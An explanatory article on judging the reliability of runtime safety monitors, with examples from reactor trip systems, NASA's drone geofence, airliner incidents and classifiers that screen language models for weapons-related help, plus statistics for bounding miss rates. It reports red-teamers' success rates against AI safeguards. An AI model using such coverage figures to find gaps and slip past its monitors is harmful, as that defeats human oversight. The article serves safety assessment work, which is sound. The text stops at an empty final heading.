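# Assessing the reliability of runtime safety monitors: testing, formal verification and bounds on failure rates

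## What a runtime safety monitor does and how it can fail

A runtime safety monitor checks another system while that system runs, and triggers a protective response when the system violates a stated safety property or is about to. The response may be to brake, shut a machine down, hand control to a person or a backup, or withhold an output. Nuclear plants, aircraft and industrial robots have such monitors, and AI companies now use them to check language models. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), lists many other names for these monitors, including safety kernel, checker, guardian agent and safety bag.

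Designers usually pair a complicated component, the *monitored system*, with a simple one, the *monitor*. The monitored system does the useful work, but it is too intricate, or too dependent on machine learning, for anyone to show that it never misbehaves. The monitor does one narrow job, and designers keep it simple so that they have some hope of showing that it works. A common version of this arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. If the monitor catches dangerous behaviour often enough, the whole can be safe even though the monitored system alone is not. Assessing the whole therefore requires working out how often is enough and how to show that the monitor achieves it.

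*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a monitor as turning a malfunction into a loss of function. The monitor doesn't repair anything, so something else has to cope with the loss, such as a second engine, a pilot, or a field empty enough for a drone to crash in.

### Three monitors

A reactor trip system shuts down a nuclear reactor. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*, when an instrument reading in the Westinghouse design crosses its limit, a switch trips and actuates relays in two parallel sets of logic. If enough relays in a set have actuated, that set opens its own circuit breaker. Either breaker alone cuts the power that holds up the control rods, which then drop into the core and stop the reaction. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy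 Activist Toolkit #11*, this takes a handful of seconds, and each signal has several sensors because a single broken one could otherwise shut down a healthy plant.

NASA's Safeguard is a separate unit carried on a drone to keep it inside permitted airspace (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*). Before the flight, the operator loads polygons, each with a floor and a ceiling, whose edges the drone must never cross. Inside each hard boundary, Safeguard sets a terminate boundary at a distance ε, the furthest the drone could travel after losing motor power. It sets a warning boundary further in, at a distance that scales with ρ × ε, where ρ is a factor above 1 that the operator can tune. Both distances change during the flight with the drone's motion. When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard signals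 the autopilot or pilot to give them a chance to turn around. If the drone goes on to reach the terminate boundary, Safeguard can cut the motors.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a runtime monitor for a language model that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In every exchange, a probe that needs little computation reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier, which examines the request and reply together and can block the answer. The two-stage design is partly meant to reduce computing costs, and *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the system, reports that it uses a fortieth of the computation of the team's baseline classifier.

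### Demands, misses and false alarms

A *demand* is a situation in which the monitor should act, such as a coolant failure, a drone on course to leave its polygon, or a request for a nerve-agent recipe that the model is about to answer. A *miss* is a failure to act in time on a demand, and a *false alarm* is an action taken when there is no demand. Littlewood and Rushby call these Type 1 and Type 2 failures.

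The *miss rate* is the probability that the monitor misses a randomly chosen demand. Safety engineers call it the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. *Coverage* is one minus the miss rate. OpenAI reports in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers (people hired to defeat safeguards) wrote while attempting six test tasks on novel biological threats. For those prompts, coverage was 93.5% and the miss rate was 6.5%.

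"Randomly chosen" has a clear meaning only when we specify what the choice is from. It should be from the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of situations in real use. This distribution is also why software can have a miss rate at all. As Rushby points out in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, a bug causes a failure every time the right circumstances come up, and the chance lies in whether they come up. A monitor's miss rate therefore changes when it is used in different surroundings, even if its bugs stay the same.

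A miss rate counts failures per demand, while the people at risk usually care about failures per hour. The two connect through the demand rate. If demands arrive at a rate of *d* per hour and the monitor misses a fraction *m* of them, then

missed demands per hour = *d* × *m*.

If a drone heads for a hard boundary once in 1,000 flight hours and its monitor misses one such demand in 1,000, the drone will breach the boundary about once in a million hours. If the same monitor is fitted to a drone with a worse autopilot that strays every ten hours, breaches will occur about every 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often, even though the monitor still misses only one demand in 1,000. Reliability requirements can be set per demand or per hour. The software-based protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B had to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 1 in 1,000. According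 to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024), the manufacturer Volocopter works to the airliner standard of one failure per billion flight hours for its aircraft.

False alarms occur while there is no demand on the monitor, which is a stretch of time rather than an event, so for a reactor or a drone the natural measure is false alarms per hour. A language model's traffic already comes in countable queries, so its false alarms can be measured per query. Anthropic reports that its classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000, in a month of use. The same probability per check would be too high for a geofence that checks its position ten times a second, because it makes 36,000 checks an hour and would order the motors off 18 times an hour.

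### One demand, from hazard to response

A miss can start anywhere between the hazard and the response, so the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviews a reactor trip system from its sensors through its logic to the devices that act. One example of a hazard is a drone flying steadily towards the edge of its polygon with a frozen autopilot.

*The property may not capture the hazard.* The polygon is a proxy for the people the drone might hit. If a crowd has gathered inside the permitted area, the monitor raises no alarm, even though it is checking the property correctly. The *property gap* is the fraction of real hazards that the property leaves unflagged even when the monitor computes it correctly. A poor property also produces false alarms. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign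 of a faulty data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast during a series of stalls, so the monitor reset the bus, and the pilots' primary instruments went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby note that this monitor worked as its designers specified, and conclude that there is little point in demanding near-flawless monitors for properties that track the real event badly.

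*The sensors may be wrong.* Satellite positions can be badly off near tall buildings, so the drone may seem to be well inside its polygon when it is not. Dill and colleagues observe that commercial drones typically run the geofence on the same sensors and processor as the autopilot. One bad position reading can then send the drone off course and keep the monitor from detecting it. A fault that defeats both systems in this way is called a *common cause*. To avoid this, Safeguard carries its own satellite receiver, inertial unit and altimeter. Even careful designs have such weak points. Littlewood and Rushby cite the 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, where the software handled spikes in the angle-of-attack readings poorly.

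*The logic may be wrong.* Even with a correct position, the monitor has to work out whether the drone is inside the polygon. One of Safeguard's methods is to cast a ray from the drone and check which edges it crosses. A rule that mishandled a ray through a corner could put the drone on the wrong side of the boundary. Faulty logic can also suppress a valid alarm. In 2005 an Airbus A340 lost two engines over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. A separate unit was monitoring the fuel levels, but the warning computer disregarded its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The fuel-control computer judged healthier had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps, but it did not count as failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added the condition to prevent false alarms.

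*A monitor's code may not match its specification.* NASA engineers write some of their monitors in Copilot, a language that a compiler translates into C. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, found that the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, where the specification gave 0. A monitor that used the sign of a closing speed could have classified a stationary object as approaching. The Copilot developers have since fixed this, along with several memory errors and other mistranslations found in the same work.

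*The response may come too late.* Safeguard's terminate boundary depends on its estimate of ε. If wind or still-spinning propellers carry the drone further than estimated, it crosses the hard boundary with its motors off, which is a miss even though the alarm was correct. NASA (2020) terminated two drones in flight to gather data on this, and analysed how a multirotor falls under both effects. When a monitor alerts a remote pilot, as the Volocopter monitors do, the time budget has to include the radio link, the display and the pilot's reaction.

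### What tests and proofs can reach

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats an old distinction between verification ("Am I building the product right?") and validation ("Am I building the right product?"). Mathematical proof is a verification tool that compares one precise object with another, such as a monitor's code with its *specification*, the exact statement of when the monitor must act. A proof about the physical world can only deal with a model of it.

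| What can go wrong | What testing reaches | What a proof reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Property misses the hazard | Only if testers judge the hazard without using the property | Nothing, unless a model describes the hazard |
| Sensors mislead | The conditions that testers create | A model of the sensors |
| Logic is wrong | The inputs that testers try | All inputs |
| Code departs from logic | The inputs that testers try | All inputs, given a sound compiler and proof tools |
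| Response is too late | Real delays, on real hardware | A model of timing and motion |

The condition on the top row is easy to overlook. Every test needs a correct answer to compare with the monitor's output. If the tester derives that answer from the property the monitor checks, the monitor of Flight 903 passes every test.

Safeguard's developers used both formal proof and testing. They proved many of its core geometric functions correct, but the proofs assumed real numbers of infinite precision, which computers don't have. To check whether rounding caused errors, they ran the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Wherever the code and the specification disagreed about a point, they checked that it lay very close to an edge. They also flew the unit close to buildings to find out what happened when the satellite signal got worse, which the geometric proofs could not show.

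Baumeister and colleagues tested their monitors on recorded flight logs, then in simulation, then on the aircraft's actual hardware, and finally tested some of them in flight. They report that most time-related behaviour did not appear until the simulation stage. For monitors flown on drones at NASA's Langley centre, Scott and colleagues proved that the C code matched the specification, and relied on randomised tests to show that the monitors stayed within their time and memory limits.

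### Chance, and not knowing the chances

Even if a coin is known to land heads exactly half the time, the next toss is unpredictable, and no amount of study will change that. If the coin might instead have any bias, the bias is also uncertain, but evidence reduces this uncertainty, since the share of heads after a few thousand tosses gives a good estimate. Littlewood and Rushby call the unpredictability of the toss *aleatory* uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world, and ignorance of the bias *epistemic* uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world.

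Testing can change an assessor's estimate of how likely a monitor is to miss without changing the monitor itself. Suppose the assessor thinks the monitor's miss rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The assessor's probability of a miss on the next demand is the average, 0.0055. The monitor then handles 100 randomly chosen demands without a miss. The chance of this result was about 90% at the lower miss rate and about 37% at the higher one. The assessor's confidence in the lower rate should therefore rise from 50% to about 71%, which reduces the probability of a miss on the next demand to about 0.0036.

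The assessor's uncertainty also does not average out over a fleet. If the true rate is 1 in 100, it is 1 in 100 in every drone that carries the same monitor in the same conditions. If an operator has a thousand of these drones and the assessor's estimate is too low, it is too low for all of them.

### Written rules and learned rules

The reactor trip system and Safeguard are *specification-based* monitors, which apply rules that people wrote. The classifier around the language model is a *learned* monitor, whose decision rule came from training on data.

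Written rules work well when sensors can measure what matters and experts can define the hazard in terms of those measurements. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. Engineers can write this as a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle a laser detects. Nobody can write a comparable rule for whether a camera image shows a runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies that task, adds that rules about the neural network's internal values would not help either, because the value of a single neuron gives no information about the safety of the landing.

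So designers fall back on data, and their choice of what to train the monitor to detect matters a good deal. Many learned monitors flag inputs that look unlike the training data. But a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs very well may still miss many of the network's errors. Dario and colleagues distinguish detecting unfamiliar inputs from detecting the network's errors, and distinguish both from checking that the system is within its intended operating conditions. That last check can often be a written rule, for instance about speed or weather.

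Learning from examples also changes where a monitor can fail. Anthropic trained its original classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written principles, which allow help with college chemistry homework and rule out help with making certain banned chemicals. The principles are in ordinary language, and training determines the exact line between the two, so there is no separate logic to inspect and no exact specification to check the code against. A proof could still show that the software computes the trained network correctly, but developers must rely mainly on tests to find out whether the network flags the right exchanges. OpenAI's 93.5% is one such test result, and it depends on which prompts the red-teamers thought of.

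## Deciding what the monitor must detect and how often it may fail

Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* divides the requirements on a safety system into what it must do and how likely it must be to do it. Engineers can calculate the required probability with simple arithmetic once somebody has decided how many accidents are tolerable. Deciding what the system must do is harder, as in-flight incidents on an Airbus A340 and an Airbus A300 showed.

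### From tolerable accidents to tolerable misses

Suppose a driverless vehicle has a learned controller that creates a hazard about once per 1,000 hours of driving, for instance by heading for a pedestrian without slowing down. A separate monitor measures the distance to obstacles by timing laser pulses (lidar) and brakes hard when a collision is coming. The operator will tolerate one accident of this kind per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. These are invented round numbers.

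Missed demands per hour equal the demand rate times the miss rate, so the largest tolerable miss rate is

tolerable accident rate ÷ demand rate = 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻³.

The monitor may miss at most 1 demand in 1,000. In a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, each driving 3,000 hours a year, the controllers would create about 3,000 hazards a year, and the monitors could miss three of them.

This answer depends heavily on the demand rate. If the controller really creates a hazard every 100 hours, the monitor may miss only 1 demand in 10,000. The calculation also counts every miss as an accident, although some pedestrians will jump out of the way. If only one miss in ten ended in a collision, the monitor could miss 1 demand in 100, but the operator would need data to support the one-in-ten figure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on airliner systems,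 places a similar burden on manufacturers. They should usually assume that an aircraft is certain to encounter the conditions it is designed for, such as landing in very poor visibility, unless they have an accepted or statistically valid figure for how often it does.

The limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands has to cover the whole chain from the lidar to the brakes. If the brakes fail on 2 demands in 10,000, and dirt or spray blinds the lidar on another 3, the rest of the monitor may miss only 5 in 10,000.

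### Aviation's one in a billion

The vehicle's operator simply picked a tolerable accident rate. Airliner manufacturers work to a figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The FAA traces this figure to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that all such hazards together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical. The regulator therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

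10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Littlewood and Rushby give another explanation, based on the life of a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each of ten systems has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are again 100 conditions to share the budget. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, any one of them has about a 1% chance of occurring during the life of the fleet. That fits the FAA's verbal standard that nobody should expect the condition to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of the type. However, if all 100 conditions occurred at the maximum allowed rate, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. For a fleet ten times as large, the expected number would be ten.

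The FAA does not accept a calculated failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed to meet them and its other design rules have had an acceptable record. It allows higher rates for less severe failures, on the order of 10⁻⁷ per hour for those that could seriously injure or kill a few people.

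The vehicle's operator could use the British method, but would also have to count the vehicle's other hazards. The 10⁻⁶ in the example is the allowance for one kind of hazard. If it were split equally among ten kinds, the braking monitor's share would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the monitor could miss only 1 demand in 10,000.

### The levels of IEC 61508

Many industries use the categories of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the strictest. Rausand gives their limits as follows.

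| Level | Probability of failure on demand, for systems with few demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems with frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The first measure applies if demands come at most once a year and at most twice as often as the operator tests the system for hidden faults. Otherwise, the hourly measure applies. The two columns agree at one demand per 10,000 hours, a little over a year.

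The example vehicle could fall under either measure. If its owner drives an hour a day, a demand comes every two or three years. If it runs 3,000 hours a year as a taxi, it has three demands a year. A monitor that misses slightly fewer than 1 demand in 1,000 reaches SIL 3 by the first measure. In the taxi, the same monitor misses slightly fewer than one demand per million hours, which is only SIL 2. A supplier who advertises a SIL 3 monitor should therefore state the demand rate on which the claim is based.

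### Fuel in the wrong tanks

All these targets concern real hazards, but a monitor responds to a property that its designers chose to represent the hazard. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking such properties from the safety case, the argument that the system as a whole is safe, rather than from the requirements of the monitored system's software. They reason that critical software usually meets its requirements, and that the remaining faults are often in the requirements themselves. One of their examples is the emergency on the Airbus A340 registered as G-VATL.

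The Airbus G-VATL left Hong Kong for London on 7 February 2005 with 311 people on board. Each of its four engines drew fuel from its own inner wing tank, and one of two computers kept those tanks topped up from others in the centre, outer wings and tail. Each computer rated its own health, and the healthier one acted as master. According to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007), automatic transfers stopped at 19:34 UTC, three hours into the flight. The master had lost the outputs that drove the pumps and valves and those that carried its warnings. It remained master, possibly because the other computer had rated itself even lower. The investigators could not settle this, partly because each computer stored only eight faults per flight and later ones had overwritten the first.

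The pilots should have received a failed-transfer warning at 19:41, when the tank for engine 1 fell below its refilling level. More transfer warnings were due over the next few hours, and a low-fuel warning was due at 02:58, when the tank was down to 1,000 kg. The master had to send all these warnings, and none reached the pilots. They opened the fuel display six times, for about 12 seconds at most, and did not notice that fuel had stopped moving between tanks. The total looked right because no fuel had leaked. At about 03:30 engine 1 ran out of fuel and stopped. Engine 4 began to fail a few minutes later, but recovered when the commander opened the valves that let engines share fuel. The aircraft still had more than 25 tonnes of fuel on board. The crew landed in Amsterdam on three engines, and nobody was hurt.

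The warning computers ignored the separate unit's low-fuel alarm because one fuel computer still seemed to be working. That alarm was due when the tank held between 704 and 840 kg of fuel, which would have been at around 03:05. Even if it had got through, the pilots would have had less than half an hour before the engine stopped. A check on how the fuel was distributed could have alerted them at 19:41, nearly eight hours before the engine stopped. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a check would also have produced few false alarms, so designers would have had less reason to suppress it.

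According to the investigators, the A340 did check whether fuel was moving between tanks as it should, but the check ran in the same computers that controlled the transfers, so one failure stopped both the transfers and the warnings. A monitor for this better property also had to be independent of those computers. Airbus later connected the separate unit so that it could trigger the low-fuel warning whatever state the fuel computers were in.

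Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, also called for alerts as early as possible in *NPA 2011-13* (2011), a proposal that followed several cases of engines starved of fuel. Under the resulting guidance, described in EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 12 Explanatory Note*, crews must get alerts for at least abnormal fuel transfers, trapped fuel and leaks, as well as low fuel. EASA's *CRD to NPA 2011-13* (2012) calls the low-fuel alert the "last chance alert".

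### A roll too fast to be believed

On 12 May 1997 American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 from Boston to Miami, levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach. The automatic throttle was not engaged, though the pilots believed it was holding 210 knots, and the aircraft slowed to about 170 knots and stalled. According to the Aviation Safety Network, it banked to 56 degrees, then pitched, yawed and rolled for about 34 seconds before the crew recovered at about 13,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured. The NTSB (1997), the US accident investigator, attributed the upset to the crew, who had let the speed fall and then used poor technique to recover from the stall.

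A monitor made the pilots' recovery harder. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), the computers that drew the main displays checked how fast incoming readings changed. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, the computers treated the data as suspect, reset themselves and ran a self-test. (Littlewood and Rushby say the reset was of a data bus.) The A300 really was rolling that fast. For two or three seconds the displays showed nothing but a white diagonal slash, and the pilots had only their standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

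The check sensibly aimed to keep false readings off the displays, and it rarely misfired. Airbus told the NTSB that this was the first reported reset during an upset. But a low average rate of false alarms was not enough here. An airliner hardly ever rolls at 40 degrees per second unless it is out of control, so the false alarms came when pilots most needed their instruments.

The NTSB recommended changing the software so that this reset could not happen during an upset. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that designers could have found a much better property for this monitor, and conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution. As one alternative, they suggest sending checksums with the data. A checksum is a number computed from a message. A mismatch on arrival shows that the message changed on the way, regardless of how violently the aircraft is moving.

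### The property gap

The monitor on Flight 903 raised a false alarm even though it was working correctly. A correct monitor can also miss hazards that the property it checks does not flag, and improving the monitor's code will not reduce this property gap.

For the example vehicle, a simple property is that the nearest obstacle in its path lies within its stopping distance. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 2 metres before the brakes engage and 10 metres afterwards, so the monitor must brake when an obstacle is 12 metres ahead. But a child running towards the road from the pavement may not enter the vehicle's path until it is only 5 metres away. Suppose that 1 hazard in 200 is of this kind. The property gap is then 0.5%, and the vehicle will have five accidents per million hours, five times the tolerable rate,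 even if its lidar, software and brakes never fail. The monitor may miss only 0.1% of hazards for all reasons together, so the property gap has to be smaller than that.

To estimate the gap, assessors need hazards identified without using the property. For the vehicle, these could come from accident reports or from people reviewing recordings of near misses. They need many, because a few dozen cannot distinguish a gap of 0.1% from one of 1%. Littlewood and Rushby argue that calling a property perfect makes no sense, because it is a model of the outside world that works better in some situations than in others. They would express how well it works as a reliability. For formally verified monitors, Rushby recommends concentrating on the choice of property, especially because of false alarms.

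### What false alarms cost

The vehicle's designers can shrink the gap by having the monitor watch a wider corridor that includes the pavement. It will then also brake for people who were never going to step into the road. To compare designs, they can put a cost on each kind of failure, as Littlewood and Rushby do. If a miss costs *c*₁ and a false alarm costs *c*₂, then

expected cost per hour = *c*₁ × missed demands per hour + *c*₂ × false alarms per hour.

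Suppose the designers measure costs in collisions, so that *c*₁ is 1, and that one needless emergency stop in 10,000 causes an equally bad collision from behind, so that *c*₂ is 0.0001. For three widths of corridor, the invented figures per million hours might be:

| Corridor | Missed demands | False alarms | Collisions from false alarms | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
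| Medium | 1 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Wide | 0.5 | 20,000 | 2 | 2.5 |

The wide corridor has the fewest misses, but it causes about twice as many collisions as the medium one. Even the medium corridor exceeds one collision per million hours once the designers count those from needless stops. They could offset these collisions by tightening the limit on misses to 0.8 in 1,000, or set a separate allowance for them. In this example, they set a separate allowance and keep the limit on misses at 1 in 1,000.

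False alarms can matter this much because they can cause a needless stop at any time, whatever the controller is doing. A miss does harm only when the controller has already created a hazard, which happens once in 1,000 hours.

Designers can also make each false alarm less disruptive by choosing a milder response. On the A340, an unnecessary fuel alarm would probably have done no more than make the pilots spend some time on a troubleshooting procedure. The vehicle could slow gently when someone is in the wide corridor and brake hard only when someone is in the narrow one, much as NASA's Safeguard warns the pilot before it cuts a drone's motors.

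False alarms can also do harm later, when people stop taking alarms seriously. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that crews of this type of A340 could expect a fuel-computer fault message on half of their flights, mostly because the clocks of two processors drifted apart. Crews reset the computer and carried on, and on G-VATL such faults had become so routine that they were "effectively disregarded". One of these messages appeared shortly after G-VATL took off from Hong Kong. When a reset failed, the pilots flew on without further concern, relying on the one remaining computer. After the incident, a software update made the messages rare.

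## Estimating the miss rate from tests

The vehicle's monitor may miss at most 1 demand in 1,000. Suppose testers present it with a series of hazards, and it brakes in time each time. An assessor has to decide how many successes in a row are needed to support the claim that the monitor meets this limit.

### A run of successes

If the monitor's miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent of each other, its chance of handling *n* demands in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A monitor that misses exactly 1 demand in 1,000 would usually get through 100 tests, but it would get through 2,995 less than 5% of the time. To find the number they need, testers choose α, the largest chance they will accept of passing a monitor that is worse than the limit. They then solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, which gives

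*n* = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 2,995 demands at 95% confidence (α = 5%) and 4,603 at 99% confidence (α = 1%). For small *p*, it is close to 3 ÷ *p* at 95% and 4.6 ÷ *p* at 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses these multiples to tabulate the evidence that each level of IEC 61508 would require. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, the upper limit of SIL 4, takes about 30,000 demands without a miss at 95% confidence.

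The 95% confidence level describes the test, not any monitor that passed it. A monitor whose miss rate exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. If a supplier submitted only monitors with miss rates slightly above the limit, about one in 20 would still pass, and all of those would exceed the limit.

The number of demands needed also depends on how much of the monitor the testers exercise. In the example, the brakes and dirt on the lidar account for half of the permitted misses. Testers who replay recorded lidar data to the software alone must therefore show a miss rate of at most 5 in 10,000, which takes 5,990 demands. Testing the whole vehicle takes half as many, provided that the brakes fail and the lidar gets dirty as often in the tests as on the road.

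### Three million hours

The learned controller creates a hazard about once in 1,000 hours, so if the testers drive around and wait for hazards to occur naturally, 2,995 demands will take about 3 million hours. This saves no time over ignoring the monitor and testing the accident rate of the whole vehicle. By Ladkin and Littlewood's table, showing fewer than one accident per million hours at 95% confidence also takes 3 million hours without an accident.

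Staging the demands shortens the test. If a crew on a test track can push a dummy pedestrian into the vehicle's path every five minutes, it will complete 2,995 demands in about 250 hours. Testers still have to measure the demand rate in ordinary driving, but this is feasible, since a hazard that occurs every 1,000 hours will appear about ten times in 10,000 hours. They also have to measure false alarms in ordinary driving, because a staged hazard cannot produce one. The medium corridor in the earlier example gives one false alarm every 500 hours.

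The drawback of staging is that the real demands on this monitor are the situations in which the controller fails to brake, and these are unlikely to resemble a typical encounter with a pedestrian. If the controller fails mostly in heavy spray, the monitor will have to work mostly in heavy spray, which also impairs lidar. A monitor that stops for 2,995 dummies on a dry track may therefore have a much higher miss rate on the road than on the track.

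### When the monitor misses one

Suppose the monitor misses one of its 2,995 demands. The observed miss rate is about 1 in 3,000, well below the limit, but this may be due to luck. To allow for that, statisticians calculate the highest miss rate at which a result this good would still have a 5% chance of occurring. This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound after the statisticians who published it in 1934. For one miss in 2,995 it is about 1.6 in 1,000, which is above the limit, so the monitor fails.

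Testers who want to tolerate one miss must plan for 4,742 demands at 95% confidence, or 6,636 at 99%. They may have good reason to. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses the exact bound to certify machine-learning systems, and shows how to calculate in advance the chance that a system with a given true error rate will pass. Applied to the vehicle, the same calculation gives:

| Misses allowed | Demands needed at 95% confidence | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
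|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 57% | 99.9% |

A monitor whose miss rate is half the maximum allowed will usually fail the shortest test, and even one whose miss rate is a tenth of the maximum will fail it about one time in four.

The testers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for no misses in 2,995 demands, see one, and decide to carry on to 4,742. A monitor exactly at the limit could then pass under either plan, so its chance of passing is about 7.6%, compared with 5% under either plan alone. Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that an ordinary confidence interval holds for a sample size fixed in advance, and that stopping when the results look satisfactory invalidates it. They instead use *confidence sequences*, which are wider intervals that hold at every sample size at once,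 so the tester may stop at any time.

### Exact bounds and Hoeffding's inequality

Assessors don't always use the exact bound. A common alternative is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of *n* independent measurements between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its true value. For a monitor with miss rate *p*, the chance of seeing no misses at all is at most e^(−2*np*²) by this inequality. Setting that equal to α gives

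*n* = ln(1/α) ÷ 2*p*².

The formula from Hoeffding's inequality has 2*p*² in the denominator, where the exact formula has roughly *p*. For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires 2.3 million demands instead of 4,603. For 10⁻⁹, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ instead of 4.6 × 10⁹. At a million tests per second, a computer would take 77 minutes to run the smaller number of tests and about 73,000 years to run the larger.

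Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality holds for any measurements between 0 and 1, including ones that vary widely from test to test. It does not use the fact that a reliable monitor's results hardly vary.

Most recent proposals for certifying AI systems avoid the problem. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact bound for controllers trained by trial and error, and warns against the usual approximations when failure rates are close to zero. The bell-curve approximation, for example, gives a margin of error of zero whenever a test produces no failures, even with only ten trials. *COIN* (2025), on question-answering models, derives both the exact bound and Hoeffding's. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact interval to harmful outputs and criticizes it because its lower end is zero when the sample contains no harmful output. That matters for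 showing that a model is unsafe, but an assessor who wants to show that a monitor's miss rate is low enough needs only the upper end.

Levy and Perl (2026) are an exception. In *Bounding the Black Box*, they propose that regulators certify AI systems statistically. Their case study is an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians, with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ taken from aviation. They point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence. Here it is the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ given above, so nobody could carry out the test.

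Levy and Perl average a robustness score over many images, so they cannot directly apply the exact bound, which covers only passes and failures. But a developer could disturb each image once at random and record whether the network still detects the pedestrian. This would estimate the same average from passes and failures, and 4.6 billion images would be enough. The result would still not be a miss rate, because Levy and Perl's procedure starts from images that the network classifies correctly and so leaves out pedestrians that the network misses even in the undisturbed image.

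### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian assessor asks a different question: given the test results, how probable is it that this monitor is good enough? To answer it, they need a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates before testing. The earlier example allowed only two rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A common choice is the uniform prior, under which every miss rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* successes and no misses, the average of the updated distribution is

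1 ÷ (*n* + 2),

which is also the assessor's probability that the monitor will miss the next demand. After 2,995 successes, it is 1 in 2,997. The assessor becomes 99% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 after 4,602 successes, one fewer than in the calculation without a prior.

The same method can deal with a miss during testing. Developers of safety-critical software normally find and fix the fault behind a failure, but fixes sometimes fail or introduce new faults. After a fix, developers may want to restart the count from zero, as if the program were new. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, suggest keeping the old results, including the failure, and assuming that the fix made no difference to reliability.

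The two policies can require quite different amounts of testing. With a uniform prior, a claim that requires 4,602 demands if there are no misses requires 9,229 in total if there is one. If the miss comes at demand 1,000, developers who restart the count will finish after 5,602 demands, while those who follow Littlewood and Wright will need another 3,627. If the miss comes at demand 4,602, the difference is only 25 demands, because restarting brings the total to 9,204.

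### The least favourable prior

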